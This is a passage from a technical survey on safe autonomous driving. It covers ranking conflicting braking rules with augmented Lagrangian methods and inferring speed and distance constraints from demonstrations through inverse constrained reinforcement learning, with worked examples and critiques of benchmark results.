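Each rule has a separate term and multiplier for each of the many recorded states where it applies. The penalty parameter $\gamma_j$ sets how fast a multiplier grows while the policy violates the corresponding rule. When the rules are compatible, the multipliers normally settle at values just large enough to make the policy satisfy the rules.

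In the late-detection example, the multipliers never settle. With $\gamma = 15$ for both rules and no regularization, the first round gives braking of 5.1 m/s² and later rounds give 5.0. The policy then violates each rule by 1 m/s², so both multipliers grow by 15 in every round. They push in opposite directions, so their growth cancels out and the braking stays at 5.0 m/s².

Dai and Zhang (2021), in *The Augmented Lagrangian Method Can Approximately Solve Convex Optimization*, proved that this is typical of convex problems, in which every local optimum is a global one. Under some technical conditions, the violations converge to the smallest possible combination while the multipliers diverge. Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor (2025), in *Augmented Lagrangian methods for infeasible convex optimization problems and diverging proximal-point algorithms*, proved under weaker conditions that when no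 feasible solution exists, the method converges to what they call the closest feasible problem. Its solutions have the smallest total squared violation and, among those, the lowest value of the original objective.

The compromise in the example is bad because, at 5 m/s², the car exceeds its cap and still hits the pedestrian at 4.9 m/s.

The braking the method settles on also depends on how the engineer writes the rules. The condition $b^2 \le 16$ permits the same braking as $b \le 4$, but exceeding the limit by the same amount counts about eight times as much. With this version and equal penalty parameters, the method settles at 4.03 m/s², almost as if the pedestrian rule were absent.

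### Ranking the two rules

The hierarchical version keeps both steps and changes only the penalty parameters, so that $\gamma_A/\gamma_B$ shrinks to zero over the rounds. Andrews and colleagues used $\gamma_A = 5/(i+1)$ in round $i$, counted from zero, and $\gamma_B = 15$ throughout. They prove that the policy then converges to a solution of

$$\min_{\hat u} f(\hat u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat u \in \arg\min_{\tilde u}\big\{\, \lVert \max(0, c_A(\tilde u)) \rVert \ :\ c_B(\tilde u) \le 0 \,\big\}$$

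The policy must obey the pedestrian rule. Among the policies that do, the learner considers only those that exceed the acceleration limit as little as possible, and from these it chooses the one that most resembles the demonstrator. If a policy can satisfy both rules, this is the same as the original problem with both constraints.

To prove this, let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the sizes of the violations of rules A and B. In each round, the method moves toward the policy with the smallest score $\gamma_A s_A^2 + \gamma_B s_B^2$. Braking at 6 m/s² obeys rule B and exceeds rule A's cap by 2 m/s², so it scores $4\gamma_A$. The policy with the smallest score therefore scores at most $4\gamma_A$, so its $s_B^2$ is at most $4\gamma_A/\gamma_B$, which goes to zero as $\gamma_A/\gamma_B$ does.

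With these parameters, the example gives braking of 5.6 m/s² after the first round and 5.96 m/s² after the fifteenth, the last round Andrews and colleagues ran. With the remaining shortfall of 0.04 m/s², the car would still reach the pedestrian at about 1 m/s. A rule that holds only in the limit therefore needs a safety margin, and their experiment includes one.

The limit is 6 m/s², although the recorded driver braked at 7. In this state, the two rules alone determine the result, regardless of the driver's action. The recording still matters because it supplies the state, and training imposes the rules only in recorded states. If the pedestrian had appeared 24 m ahead, any braking between 3 and 4 m/s² would have satisfied both rules, and the driver's action would have determined the result within that range.

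The theorem assumes that the problem is convex and that some policy can satisfy the pedestrian rule. Both rules in the example are convex in the policy's actions, but training a neural network is not a convex problem, so whether the ranking works for neural networks has to be tested by experiment.

### The pedestrian on the simulated track

Andrews and colleagues tested the method on a toy car that drives round a stadium-shaped track with a crosswalk. They used a kinematic bicycle model, which merges each pair of wheels into one and ignores skidding. The state consists of position, heading and speed $v$, and the policy chooses the forward acceleration $a$ and the tangent $\tau$ of the steering angle. Rule A limits total acceleration, including the sideways part in bends:

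$$a^2 + \Big(\frac{v^2}{L}\,\tau\Big)^2 \le 2.5^2$$

where $L$ is the distance between the axles. Rule B applies only while a pedestrian is visible and requires $a \le -v^2/(2d)$, with a margin in the distance $d$.

The demonstrations came from a simulated expert, a path-following controller with random noise in its steering and acceleration. When a pedestrian appeared, the expert braked at a constant rate, drawn from the range 2 to 3, regardless of the distance to the pedestrian. Some demonstrations therefore broke the acceleration limit, and others ended in a collision. The dataset had 1,000 trajectories, each 16 seconds long. The car started at speeds of 1.2 to 1.9, which is roughly walking pace if the units are metres per second.

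The researchers trained three policies and tested them in 2,000 simulated drives of 13 seconds.

| Driver | Collisions | Acceleration limit |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated expert | 18% | Exceeded |
| Acceleration limit only | 31% | Respected |
| Both rules, equal penalties | 14% | Exceeded, but less than by the expert |
| Both rules, pedestrian first | 0% | Exceeded |

The order of the results fits the theory. However, Andrews and colleagues show violations of the acceleration limit only as histograms, so they give no number for how much extra acceleration the ranked policy needed to avoid the collisions.

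Two further comparisons would have helped. A policy trained with the pedestrian rule alone might also have avoided every collision, in which case the only benefit of ranking would be gentler driving, which the collision rates do not measure. A clone with no constraints would have shown how much of the rise from 18% to 31% is due to the acceleration limit. Training with a squared error makes the network brake at the average of the expert's random rates. If the expert drew those rates evenly, the average is 2.5, exactly the limit, so imitation itself may account for some of the extra collisions.

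The policy with equal penalties is also a weaker baseline than its name suggests. The experiment used the squared form of the acceleration limit and the plain form of the pedestrian rule, which probably made the policy favour the acceleration limit. A fixed weight in favour of pedestrians might have closed much of the gap, but an engineer would have to find that weight, which ranking avoids.

### Who sets the order

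A fatal crash in 2018 shows how dangerous the opposite order can be. A test car run by Uber's self-driving group struck a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the program recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph (19 m/s). The program limited braking to 7 m/s² and increases in braking to 5 m/s² per second. Reaching full permitted braking would therefore have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left before impact.

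The program delayed braking for one second to check the hazard and give the human operator time to take over. The operator had been looking down and looked back at the road only about one second before impact. The program then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, because its designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to soften a collision it could not prevent. Uber changed this after the crash.

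Uber used the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily. The toy experiment has no false alarms, because the policy always receives correct information about whether a pedestrian is there. With real sensors, a strict ranking would also need a rule for how certain a detection must be before the pedestrian rule takes over.

Some developers write down how they rank the rules. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) described a format they used on nuTonomy's cars that ranks rules from law, ethics and local culture by priority. Each rule has a measure of how badly a trajectory violates it. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) defines one trajectory as at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some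 higher-priority rule less. The order can be partial, so an engineer need not rank every pair of rules.

Such rankings can fit human judgement. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) ranked driving rules such as avoiding collisions and staying on the correct side of the road, and found that the ranking aligned well with a public dataset of human preferences between trajectories. They also describe a real case in which a Waymo car swerved out of its lane to avoid a fallen scooter rider, which few people would object to. In another, a Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which put comfort above keeping to the correct side of the road.

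Passengers benefit from a limit on braking while the pedestrian bears the risk, which is a good reason not to let manufacturers and their customers alone decide which rule takes priority. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. The draft text, quoted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) by the law firm Sidley, requires that the system's driving not cause a collision and that the system aim to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. It sets no quantitative performance requirements. Regulators can thus decide which rule takes priority and still let developers choose the braking limit and the distance at which the pedestrian rule applies.

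### What a ranked rule still guarantees

The theorem guarantees only that no policy obeying the higher rule violates the lower rule less. It doesn't limit the size of the violation. Passengers who rely on a cap of 4 m/s² may experience 6 or 8 m/s², and a driver close behind may not be able to stop in time.

The guarantee for the higher rule also has a gap, because the rule applies to the action the network outputs. If the pedestrian is only 8 m away, the car in the example has to brake at 9 m/s². The network can output 9 and satisfy the rule, but the brakes deliver only 8 and the car hits the pedestrian at 4 m/s. Andrews and colleagues cap the braking that their rule can require, but a policy can then obey the rule and still collide.

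The physical limit of the brakes should therefore take priority over both rules. In some states the car can then only minimize its violation of the pedestrian rule, which requires a measure of how bad a collision is. Chang and colleagues use kinetic energy, adding the energy the car loses to the energy the pedestrian gains. Braking from 12 to 4 m/s before impact leaves the car with a ninth of its kinetic energy, so by this measure hard braking is worthwhile even when it cannot prevent the collision.

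The method of Andrews and colleagues applies its rules only during training, in recorded states, and does not check them while the car drives. A run-time safety filter could add that check, but it would need the same ranking of the two rules. If it required both, it would have no permissible action when a pedestrian stepped out 12 m ahead.

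## Inferring speed and distance limits from motorway data

In most of the methods described so far, engineers wrote the safety rules for following distance, braking or lane changes by hand. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers such rules from demonstrations. The engineer supplies a reward, such as points for speed, and the algorithm looks for ways the demonstrator could have earned more reward but did not. If drivers are in a hurry but never follow another car at 5 m, a rule against such short gaps would explain why.

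ICRL takes the reward as given because recordings alone cannot separate a rule from a preference.

### The rule that best explains forgone reward

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a calculation. Fischer and colleagues fixed the list of safe actions and learned the reward. Scobee and Sastry fix the reward and search for the constraint, using the same maximum entropy model. For a constraint $C$ and a set $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ demonstrations, the probability of the demonstrations is

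$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N} \prod_{\xi \in \mathcal{D}} e^{R(\xi)}\, \mathbf{1}[\xi \text{ obeys } C], \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi \text{ obeys } C} e^{R(\xi)}$$

where $R(\xi)$ is the total reward of trajectory $\xi$. If a single demonstration breaks $C$, the probability is zero. For every other constraint the product is the same, and only $Z(C)$ changes. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the largest share of the driving that the model would otherwise expect, without removing any demonstration.

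Suppose each drive has one constant speed (20, 30 or 40 m/s) and one constant gap (10, 20 or 40 m), giving nine possible drives. Each extra 10 m/s adds 3 points to a drive's score, and the gap does not affect it. Half of the recorded drivers travel at 30 m/s with a 20 m gap, and half at 30 m/s with a 40 m gap. Without a constraint, the model assigns a probability of 95% to driving at 40 m/s and only 1.6% to each recorded combination.

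| Candidate rule | Share of expected drives removed | Do all recorded drives obey it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never 40 m/s | 95.0% | Yes |
| Never a 10 m gap | 33.3% | Yes |
| Never 20 m/s | 0.2% | Yes |
| Never 30 m/s | 4.7% | No |
| Never a 20 m gap | 33.3% | No |
| Never a 40 m gap | 33.3% | No |

The algorithm adds the constraint "never 40 m/s", which raises the probability of each recorded combination to 32%. It then repeats the comparison among the remaining drives. Forbidding the 10 m gap removes a third of them and raises that probability to 48%. Forbidding 20 m/s as well would raise it only to 50%.

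The algorithm needs a stopping criterion, because otherwise the best constraint is always to forbid everything that nobody did. Scobee and Sastry stop when the next rule would reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recorded distribution and the model's by less than 0.1. In the example, the two accepted rules reduce the divergence by 3.0 and 0.4, while the rule against 20 m/s would reduce it by only 0.05, so the algorithm stops with the right two limits.

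The inferred limits depend heavily on the reward. Suppose drivers prefer 30 m/s and lose 3 points at either 20 or 40 m/s. Forbidding 40 m/s now removes only 4.5% of the expected drives, which is below the threshold, so the same recordings no longer imply a speed limit. They still imply a rule against the 10 m gap, but only because this reward gives drivers no other reason to avoid short gaps.

Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a simulated grid and on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They first learned the walkers' reward from recordings without the obstacle, a sensible alternative to guessing it. The algorithm then found the obstacle, but it missed some of the obstacle's cells and wrongly marked three others as forbidden.

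The method needs a finite set of states and demonstrations without any violations. The second condition is harder to meet on a motorway, because human drivers often break the rules that engineers write for them, as the lane-change studies showed. A single driver at 40 m/s among thousands would eliminate the speed limit from the candidate constraints.

### Alternating between the policy and the constraint

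Real speeds and gaps vary continuously, so nobody can list every candidate rule. In 2021 Shehryar Malik and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network $\phi(s,a)$, whose output lies between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the resulting procedure as a loop:

1. Train a policy to collect as much of the given reward as possible while keeping its expected cost, based on $1 - \phi$, under a small limit.
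2. Let the policy drive in a simulator.
3. Adjust $\phi$ so that it rises where the demonstrator drove and falls where the policy drove.
4. Return to the first step, and stop when the policy drives like the demonstrator.

The adjustment follows the gradient of the log-likelihood. Per demonstration, this is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\Big[\nabla_\theta \sum_t \log \phi_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\Big[\nabla_\theta \sum_t \log \phi_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

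where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. It has the same form as the gradient of maximum entropy IRL, with demonstrated behaviour minus expected behaviour.

Suppose $\phi$ has one adjustable entry for each of the nine drives in the grid, and all entries start at the same value. The policy then drives at 40 m/s in 95% of cases, or 32% for each gap, while no demonstrator drives at that speed. The gradient for $\log\phi$ is therefore $0 - 0.32 = -0.32$ at each of the three drives at 40 m/s. At each of the two recorded combinations it is $0.50 - 0.016 = +0.48$. At 30 m/s with a 10 m gap it is only $-0.016$, because the policy has rarely chosen that drive so far.

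The first update thus mainly lowers $\phi$ at 40 m/s. Once the policy no longer drives at that speed, it drives at 30 m/s with a 10 m gap in 32% of cases, and the gradient there reaches $-0.32$. The loop finds the two limits in the same order as in the list. At 20 m/s the gradient stays close to zero, so a regularization term that favours high values of $\phi$ can outweigh it.

In maximum entropy IRL, crash-free demonstrations push the weight on crashing down without limit. In ICRL, the same pressure drives $\phi$ towards zero, which means that the action is forbidden. But $\phi$ also falls wherever the policy goes and the demonstrator happened not to, even if it is safe there.

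### Known limits in replayed motorway traffic

Researchers need to know the true constraint to check whether an algorithm has found it. Nobody knows the exact limits that human drivers obey, so Liu and colleagues set their own. They divided the highD recordings into 3,041 scenarios and let a learned policy control one car in each, while the other cars followed their recorded paths. One version of the task limits speed to 40 m/s, and the other requires a distance of at least 20 m from other vehicles.

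To produce the demonstrations, Liu and colleagues trained an agent by constrained reinforcement learning with the true limit, let it drive in the replayed traffic, and discarded every drive in which it broke the limit. They introduce the task as learning from human drivers' trajectories, but the human data supply only the surrounding traffic and the scenarios' starting conditions. The benchmark therefore tests whether an algorithm can recover one simple rule from an agent optimising a known reward, which is much easier than recovering a person's rules.

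They compared four methods:

- GACL (generative adversarial constraint learning) adapts adversarial imitation. It adds the logarithm of the classifier's output to the reward, which amounts to a very large penalty for forbidden actions.
- BC2L (binary classifier constraint learning) trains a classifier to separate the demonstrations from the policy's driving and treats its output as the constraint.
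- MECL (maximum entropy constraint learning) is the loop described above.
- VICRL (variational ICRL) follows the same loop but learns a probability distribution for $\phi$ in each state instead of a single value.

A drive counts as a violation if the car breaks the limit at any point. The reward includes only what the car collected before the first violation.

| Method | Speed limit: violations | Speed limit: reward | Distance limit: violations | Distance limit: reward |
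|---|---|---|---|---|
| GACL | 14% | −19.1 | 19% | −17.0 |
| BC2L | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
| MECL | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
| VICRL | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

GACL has the fewest violations because it often leaves the road early, which also explains its poor rewards. Among the other three, VICRL has the lowest violation rates, but it still breaks the speed limit in about a quarter of drives and the distance limit in almost a third. The rewards of these three have standard deviations of about 11 points, far larger than the differences between their average rewards. When both limits apply at once, the violation rates hardly change but the rewards fall considerably.

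None of the methods reliably prevented collisions, and Liu and colleagues found this failure especially clear in the task with the distance limit. A distance limit does little to prevent collisions when the policy breaks it in a third of drives.

The car would not have been safe even with perfect compliance. At 40 m/s a car covers 20 m in half a second. Braking at 5 m/s², it needs 160 m to stop, so a car 20 m behind a stationary obstacle is far outside the safe set. Even behind a car travelling at the same speed, it would need a gap of more than 60 m if that car can brake at 8 m/s².

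Liu and colleagues chose these numbers to make the test informative. They had tried speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s, but in many scenarios the ego vehicle was already above them at the start, so no policy could have complied. They also tried minimum distances of 40 m and 60 m, the latter matching the common two-second rule at highD's average speed of about 30 m/s. At both distances, even the agent trained on the true rule performed badly, because it learned to drive off the road to keep its distance. The benchmark measures how well an algorithm infers a rule and is of little use for judging whether the rule is a good one.

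A policy can also obey the rule even if the algorithm has not found it. On small grid maps, where the researchers could draw the inferred constraint next to the true one, most methods reproduced the expert's routes well but usually forbade far more cells than the true constraint did. The next section covers a proof of what such methods recover.

### Limits that hold on average

Human drivers sometimes break their own rules, which makes hard constraints difficult to learn from them. In a simulated robot task, Liu and colleagues added violations to 20%, 50% and 80% of the demonstrations, and the learned policies broke the rule more often as that share rose. In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) instead infer an expected constraint, which the demonstrator needs to meet only on average.

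Let $J_\pi(r)$ and $J_\pi(c)$ be the expected discounted totals of reward and cost under policy $\pi$, and let $\beta$ be the budget. Their method alternates between two problems:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi J_\pi(r) \ \text{ subject to } \ J_\pi(c) \le \beta$$

$$c^* = \arg\max_c \min_{\pi \in \Pi} J_\pi(c) \ \text{ subject to } \ J_{\pi_E}(c) \le \beta$$

The first finds the best policy under the current cost function and adds it to a list $\Pi$. The second chooses a new cost function that maximizes the lowest cost of any policy in $\Pi$, while keeping the cost of the expert's policy $\pi_E$ within the budget $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value used for highD, the expert could take one fully forbidden step early in one of every ten drives.

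Gaurav and colleagues prove that this converges to the expert's behaviour if no other policy earns exactly the expert's reward. In their proof, a cost proportional to the reward is enough to rule out all the other policies on the list. If the expert collects 10 points and the others collect more, the cost $c = \beta r / 10$ puts the expert exactly at the budget $\beta$ and the others over it. Such a constraint fits the expert's driving perfectly but contains no information about danger.

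The implementation replaces the second problem with an easier one, which maximises the average cost over a mixture of the earlier policies, so the guarantee no longer holds. The method still worked well on four toy problems with known constraints. The mean squared error of the inferred constraint was 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for the ICRL method of Malik and colleagues.

The driving experiment used about 100 human trajectories from one highD scenario. The reward was for reaching the end of the road without a collision, and the cost depended on the ego vehicle's speed and the distance from its centre to the centre of the car in front. The inferred minimum distance was about 60–80 m at 20 m/s and 125–150 m near 40 m/s, or roughly three to four seconds of travel. Two other methods gave similar distances at the lower speed but 160–180 m at the higher one, and they classified more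 of the states the drivers visited as forbidden.

These distances are longer than the two-second rule requires, and some recorded drivers came closer, which is allowed because the constraint only has to hold in expectation. But the inferred distance roughly doubles when the speed doubles, while the stopping distance quadruples. With braking of 5 m/s², the inferred distance is more than the 40 m needed to stop from 20 m/s but less than the 160 m needed from 40 m/s. The constraint also ignores the speed of the car in front, so it is the same whether that car is pulling away or standing still.

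Gaurav and colleagues report the shape of the constraint they inferred from highD but no collision rates, and they had no true constraint to compare it with. They also inferred a constraint from about 1,000 human lane changes in exiD, a related dataset. This second constraint mostly requires the car to move towards its target lane, which is reasonable, but they had selected lane changes with no other vehicles nearby.

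### A network that learns what drivers avoid

Rezaee and Yadmellat (2021), in *How To Not Drive*, put the inferred constraint inside a conventional planner. They argue that a simple cost function for comfort and speed is easy to write, but the right limits depend on the situation. For example, a fixed clearance for passing parked cars works on most roads but can leave the planner with no path on a narrow one.

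The planner generates 91 candidate paths by combining seven sideways positions with 13 speeds from 0 to 24 m/s. It discards every path that the constraint network forbids and picks the remaining path with the lowest simple cost. This replaces the slow first step of the ICRL loop, so the program does not need to train a new policy after each change to the constraint.

To train the constraint, the researchers used human driving trajectories from the public NGSIM dataset, recorded by overhead cameras on the US-101 highway in California. They first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on images of the recorded traffic. An autoencoder reconstructs situations badly if they are unlike those in its training images. When the researchers gave it an artificial image with another car much too close to the ego vehicle, that car was missing from the reconstruction.

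Training then repeats three steps. The planner chooses a path for each recorded situation under the current constraint. The program labels states on that path as forbidden if the autoencoder flags them as unfamiliar, and labels the human driver's states as allowed. The constraint network then learns from both sets of labels. The familiarity test is needed because the planner's path can differ from the driver's and still be ordinary driving.

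With the finished constraint, 0.5% of the planned paths led to a collision and 0.3% left the road. In another 1.6% of cases, no candidate path satisfied the constraint, so the planner had no path to follow. Rezaee and Yadmellat therefore consider their constraint rather restrictive. A car on the road would need a fallback for these cases, such as the ranked rules of Andrews and colleagues.

The collision rate is hard to judge because the paper reports no result for the same planner without the constraint. Each test also covered a single plan that started from a human driver's state, so the planner never had to recover from its own earlier decisions, and the other cars did not react. A rate of 0.5% per plan would be far too high for a car that makes a new plan several times a second, although successive plans are not independent.

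### Readable rules from the same recordings

*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) infers constraints as inequalities that a person can read, whereas a neural network has no rule that an engineer can inspect. DRIVE, which a later section covers, also infers rules from driving data.

An ordinary decision tree separates two classes, but careful demonstrations contain only one, safe driving. A one-class tree estimates how densely the recorded values lie along each feature, such as speed or gap, and splits the data into the intervals where they cluster. Repeating this with further features produces a set of boxes around the recorded driving, and the method forbids everything outside them. This step uses neither a reward nor a simulator.

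The researchers use the reward later, when they simplify the rules. They train a policy by constrained reinforcement learning with the full set of rules and count how often it breaks each one. If the share of checks in which it breaks a rule is below a threshold (0.001 for highD), they delete the rule. A rule that the policy never breaks in pursuit of reward probably does not explain anything the drivers did.

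From human driving in highD, the tree produced rules that require a forward speed between 20.67 and 47.47 m/s, a distance of at least 18.83 m to the cars ahead and behind in the same lane, a sideways speed below about 1 m/s, and minimum distances to the road edges. More complicated rules depend on the lane and on several cars at once.

The inferred distance limit depends heavily on the choice of method. Near 40 m/s, Gaurav and colleagues inferred a minimum distance of 125–150 m from human drivers in highD, while the tree's basic rule, from the same dataset, allows less than 19 m. Part of the difference comes from measuring between the centres of the cars and from using different subsets of the data, but most of it probably comes from how each method sets its limit. The tree encloses nearly everything that drivers did at any speed, including the shortest gaps, whereas the expected constraint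 depends on the balance between the drivers' states and those of reward-seeking policies.

Bad rules are easy to spot because the rules are readable. The lower speed limit of 20.67 m/s is 74 km/h, so a car that obeyed it could not slow down for a traffic jam. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm rejected a similar rule against 20 m/s in the grid example, but this one remained after the simplification. Baert and colleagues themselves call another rule debatable because it pushes a car in the right lane to move left when the left lane is empty, which is the opposite of what German law requires.

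They report training curves in which policies trained with the rules collided and left the road less often than both policies trained without them and policies trained with a hand-designed reward that penalized both events. However, in their theoretical argument for safety, they wrongly assume that a union of boxes is convex. If one box allows low speeds with short gaps and another allows high speeds with long gaps, a point halfway between a point in one box and a point in the other can lie outside both.

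### How much confidence the data allow

With few demonstrations, an algorithm can easily infer a limit that is too loose or too strict, and a single estimate does not show how uncertain it is. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the engineer chooses a confidence level, and the method is designed to infer a constraint that, with that probability, is at least as strict as the true one.

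The new method, CA-ICRL, uses a network that outputs a Beta distribution for a trajectory's feasibility, as VICRL does. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues interpret feasibility as the share of people who would judge the trajectory safe. VICRL ends up with an average constraint, while CA-ICRL uses a low quantile. At 90% confidence, this is the 10% quantile, which the true share exceeds with 90% probability.

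Suppose the distribution has parameters 9 and 1, and so a mean of 0.9. Its 10% quantile is 0.77, so the method treats the trajectory as considerably less safe than it would if it used the mean. With ten times as much evidence in the same proportion, the parameters are 90 and 10. The mean is still 0.9, but the quantile rises to 0.86, so more data loosen the constraint at the same confidence level.

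This also lets the engineer test whether there are enough demonstrations. The engineer sets a confidence level and a minimum reward, then trains a policy under the inferred constraint. If the policy's reward falls below the minimum, the constraint is too strict for the purpose, and the engineer can collect more demonstrations or accept a lower confidence level. On a simulated walking robot, higher confidence led to fewer violations and less reward, as expected.

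Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues tested their method on the highD driving tasks of Liu and colleagues, with a confidence of 70%. They report fewer violations and more reward than with the four earlier methods they tested. They refer to human trajectories but say they prepared the data in the same way as the benchmark, so a trained agent probably supplied these demonstrations too.

The confidence level does not limit the violation rate. A constraint that is strict enough with 70% probability could lead to violations in many drives or none, depending on how well the policy obeys it. On the simulated robots, the violation rate fell below 30% in four of five tasks. The calculation also assumes the reward is correct, and a wrong reward can produce a wrong limit however many demonstrations there are.

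### Two methods from 2026

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (February 2026), Papadopoulos and Vouros proposed SafeQIL, a method that infers no explicit constraint. They object that ICRL judges a whole trajectory by multiplying the feasibility of its steps. With 100 steps at 0.99 each, the product is 0.37, so a long drive can look unsafe even though every step looks fine. A policy that has taken one doubtful step also gains little by returning to safety.

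SafeQIL works on the Q-values of single steps. A classifier estimates whether a state resembles the demonstrated ones. If the state is unfamiliar, SafeQIL looks up a demonstrated state for comparison and penalizes any Q-value above that of the demonstrator's action there. For example, if the demonstrator's action is worth 6 and the learner estimates 10 for its own action in the unfamiliar state, the loss is $(10-6)^2 = 16$. If the learner estimates 5, the loss is zero. This keeps the learner from valuing an unfamiliar shortcut much more highly than what the demonstrator did, while actions that lead back to familiar states keep their value.

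Papadopoulos and Vouros tested the method on simulated robots, not road traffic. They recorded 40 human demonstrations by keyboard for each of four tasks, two of which use a small wheeled robot called Car. Each cell below gives the safety cost, which should be low, and then the reward.

| Task | Human | No constraint | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach a goal | 0 / 11.4 | 49.2 / 27.5 | 63.0 / 21.9 | 34.2 / 5.3 |
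| Point robot, circle | 0 / 24.3 | 392.2 / 58.8 | 5.5 / 26.3 | 29.3 / 27.1 |
| Car robot, press buttons | 0 / 14.1 | 299.3 / 19.5 | 34.7 / −14.1 | 70.1 / −3.8 |
| Car robot, push a box | 0 / 7.5 | 245.4 / 1.5 | 55.8 / −9.1 | 57.2 / −0.6 |

SafeQIL lowers the safety cost in every task compared with training without a constraint. VICRL has a lower cost in three of the four tasks, but its reward collapses in the two Car tasks. Neither method comes close to the human demonstrators, who had no safety cost and, in three tasks, far more reward than SafeQIL.

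All the ICRL loops above need a policy that explores forbidden behaviour, because they learn the constraint from the difference between this policy and the demonstrator. This is harmless in a simulator but rules out learning with a real car. An earlier method avoids exploration during training but requires existing recordings from policies that may break the constraint. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) presents a method that needs only safe demonstrations and a known reward.

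The inference relies on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold at the best solution of a smooth constrained problem under mild assumptions. If a slight change in action would still increase the reward, an optimal demonstrator must be at the boundary of a constraint that rules out the change. The slope of the reward then equals $\lambda$ times the slope of the constraint function $c$, with $\lambda \ge 0$, $c \le 0$ and $\lambda c = 0$.

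For example, let the reward be 1 point per m/s of speed, and let the candidate rule be a minimum gap of 1.5 seconds, $c = 1.5v - g \le 0$. If we ignore how the gap changes over time, the speed condition is $1 = 1.5\lambda$, so $\lambda \approx 0.67$. Because $\lambda$ is positive, $c$ must be zero, and a driver at 20 m/s should have a gap of 30 m. A driver at that speed with a gap of 60 m could have gone faster under this rule, so either the true rule is stricter or the driver wanted something other than speed.

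Zhang and colleagues train a neural network for $c$ to satisfy an approximate version of these conditions at every demonstrated step. They also fit a model of how the system moves and use it to generate trajectories that are close to the demonstrations but would have earned more reward. The demonstrator did not choose these trajectories, so the program treats them as examples of forbidden behaviour, although no vehicle ever carries them out.

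They report that, in simulated robotic control tasks, their method learns safer policies from less data than earlier methods that learn from fixed recordings. They name autonomous driving as an application, but two assumptions would need particular care there. The motion model learns only from safe behaviour but has to be accurate slightly beyond it, where another driver might brake or swerve in response. The demonstrations also have to be locally optimal. If a driver leaves a long gap out of habit, the method would infer a limit where there is none.

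## What an inferred constraint represents, and whether it transfers to another vehicle

Liu and colleagues could compare an inferred speed limit with the one they had set. The right answer is less clear for collisions, because a driver who never crashes stays out of both the failure set, where a crash has already happened, and the larger backward reachable tube, where a crash can no longer be avoided. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved that ICRL finds the tube under ideal conditions. The tube depends on the vehicle's brakes and steering, so a constraint inferred from one vehicle can be wrong for another.

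### Two rules that permit the same driving

Let $F$ be the failure set and $B$ the tube, which includes $F$. For any measure $P$ of how well a policy performs, the lemma is

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\{P(\pi) : \pi \text{ never enters } F\} = \arg\max_{\pi}\{P(\pi) : \pi \text{ never enters } B\}$$

A policy that enters $B$ will enter $F$ whatever it does next, so a policy that never enters $F$ never enters $B$. Conversely, a policy that never enters $B$ never enters $F$, because $F$ is part of $B$. The two rules therefore permit the same policies, so the best permitted policies are the same.

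Suppose a car that can brake at 8 m/s² approaches a parked obstacle. One driver's only rule is not to hit it, while another's is to keep the gap above the stopping distance, $v^2/16$, which is 25 m at 20 m/s. Every safe recording of the first driver could equally have come from the second. Recordings of clumsier drivers would not help distinguish the two rules, because the argument holds for any safe policy, not just the best one. In *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) had already used this fact to generate simulated demonstrations. They added a controller that keeps the system out of the tube, and noted that the best trajectory stays the same.

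The proof assumes that a car in the tube will crash. But Qadri and colleagues define the tube by the worst possible disturbance, and in traffic the disturbances include other drivers. In an earlier example, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² had to stay more than 15 m behind a car that might brake at 8 m/s². A driver who follows at 10 m is inside that tube but usually doesn't crash, so the recording counts as safe. An algorithm trained on such recordings would infer a smaller set than the worst-case tube.

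### What exact inference recovers

Safe demonstrations are consistent with $F$, with $B$ and with any set in between, so the algorithm's design determines which one it returns. ICRL alternates between training a policy and updating the constraint. Qadri and colleagues analysed a single round, starting with no constraint. The first policy maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, which gives it some probability of visiting every state. A classifier then learns to separate its states from the demonstrator's. The best possible classifier outputs

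$$\hat c(s) = \log \frac{\rho_0(s)}{\rho_E(s)}$$

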